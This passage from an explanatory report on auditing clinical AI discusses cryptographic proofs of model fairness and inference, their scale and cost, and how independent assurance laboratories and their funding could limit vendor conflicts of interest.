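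A commitment does not show which model is running in the hospital. *FairProof* (2024) has the developer prove that each prediction came from the committed weights. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) also uses commitments from customers. A hospital would commit to each chart when submitting it, so the vendor could not alter its record of past queries before an audit. Either method would require a new commitment and a new fairness proof for each model update and for each hospital that trained the model on its own patients.

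Even then, the proof may not cover every part of the product. The British security think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes an AI model from the system built around it and notes that the same model can carry different risks in different systems. For example, a proof about the language model in a note-writing assistant would not show whether the speech recogniser misheard patients with strong accents.

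Proofs are least useful for finding the cause of a failure and for detecting problems nobody thought to check for. If the vendor cannot prove its claim, the hospital does not learn whether the training data, the label or the threshold is at fault. If the vendor proves that sensitivity is similar for men and women, the model could still miss most cases in young adults. An auditor with query access can investigate an odd result immediately, but an auditor who relies on proofs needs the vendor's cooperation and another proof for each new question.

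### How large a model the proofs can handle

Fairness proofs have lagged behind proofs that a model produced a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues report that *FairProof*'s method had handled models with at most 130 parameters, and they estimate that another method would take 343,000 seconds (about four days) for a network with 62,000. Their own system handled 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

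Proofs of single answers now work for very large language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which had been tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system that proved all 4,096 tokens of a sequence in a 32-billion-parameter model.

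| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FairProof*'s method | Fairness for individual inputs | 130 | Several minutes |
| FairZK | An upper limit on the gap between groups | 47 million | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM | One run of the model | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| Sable | A 4,096-token sequence, without hiding the weights fully | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
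| FlashProve | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per text, in batches |

None of these models is a commercial clinical product. The two largest systems also have limits that would affect a medical audit. Solberg warns that Sable would leak closed weights after about 20,000 proofs, so it suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof covers only the most likely next token. That would be enough for a triage test that asks for one letter, but not for a drafted clinical note, and the transcript of a 15-minute consultation would probably exceed 1,024 tokens anyway. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

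The proofs in both systems also cover a slightly different model from the one a company would normally serve. Ordinary language models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware, while the proofs need exact whole numbers. Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original in 86% of positions. A vendor could serve the whole-number version so that the proof applies to the real product, but any loss of accuracy would then affect patients.

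Song tries to avoid the substitution by checking random samples of the original calculation. At the default settings, though, a dishonest provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. The version with full replies has so far run on much smaller models, and it took 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion parameters. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is far faster, with checks that take about 12 milliseconds, but it reveals some of the weights to the verifier.

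Researchers are also working on proofs about training, which could eventually help with questions that auditors cannot answer from a model's weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proved part of the training calculation for a 512-token sample in 16 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and in 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A developer might one day prove that it trained its model on a particular committed dataset, but an auditor would still need to check whether the diagnoses in it were right.

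Proofs for an occasional audit already cost little. Solberg puts a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 400 charts of that length would cost about $26 and take ten hours on one GPU. Proving every answer in routine care would be expensive, because FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A hospital could instead require proofs for a random sample of answers, chosen after the vendor has committed to them all.

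Trusting the software is also a practical problem. FlashProve's developers used a proof-checking program to verify its protocol but, as Pogorelec notes, do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. A hospital would have to rely on specialists to check that.

### Independent assessors and who pays them

A hospital without analysts could hire an outside laboratory to test a product, either on its own data or in an enclave. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Shah, Halamka and colleagues, proposed a network of laboratories that would test health AI on patient data from different places and publish the results. Small hospitals could have used test results that they could not afford to produce themselves. The plan was associated with CHAI, and its writers included CHAI's chief executive and officials from the FDA and ONC.

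Critics questioned the plan's independence. The likely hosts were large academic health systems, some of which develop their own AI and could end up testing competitors' products. The people who wrote the standards also had a stake in them. CHAI lists staff from large and small technology firms among its workgroup members. Their knowledge of the products would have made the standards more practical, but they were helping to set tests that their employers might have to pass. In 2024, several Republican members of Congress objected to giving such a group a role in regulation. CHAI's draft rules for certifying laboratories, released that October, required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers.

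The network has not become part of American regulation. Officials in the Trump administration distanced themselves from CHAI in 2025, and the coalition put more of its effort into guidance for hospitals, including some published with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. No federal rule requires developers to have their products tested by an assurance laboratory, so the laboratories depend on developers or hospitals that choose to pay.

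If the vendor pays the laboratory, the laboratory has a reason to please it, since the vendor may hire someone else after a harsh report. Selective publication can mislead even when every laboratory is honest. If a vendor hires four laboratories to test a model whose true sensitivity is 80%, each on 200 sepsis cases, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one will measure 84% or more, and the vendor could publish only that result. Registering every test in advance and publishing all the results would prevent this.

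Financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit, have faced the same conflict for much longer. Casper and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules for financial audits, which include common standards, confidentiality terms and legal limits on conflicts of interest. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars audit firms from selling many consulting services to the public companies they audit, and requires the lead partner to hand over the work after five years. A similar rule for clinical AI could stop a laboratory from certifying a model after advising the vendor on how to build it.

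Such rules reduce the conflict, but the vendor still chooses and pays the assessor. A stronger arrangement would be for vendors to pay into a common fund and for a regulator or a group of hospitals to assign the laboratory. Hospitals could also share the cost themselves, so that the laboratory would work for the people who have to rely on its results. If a test cost $200,000 and 100 hospitals used the product, each would pay $2,000.
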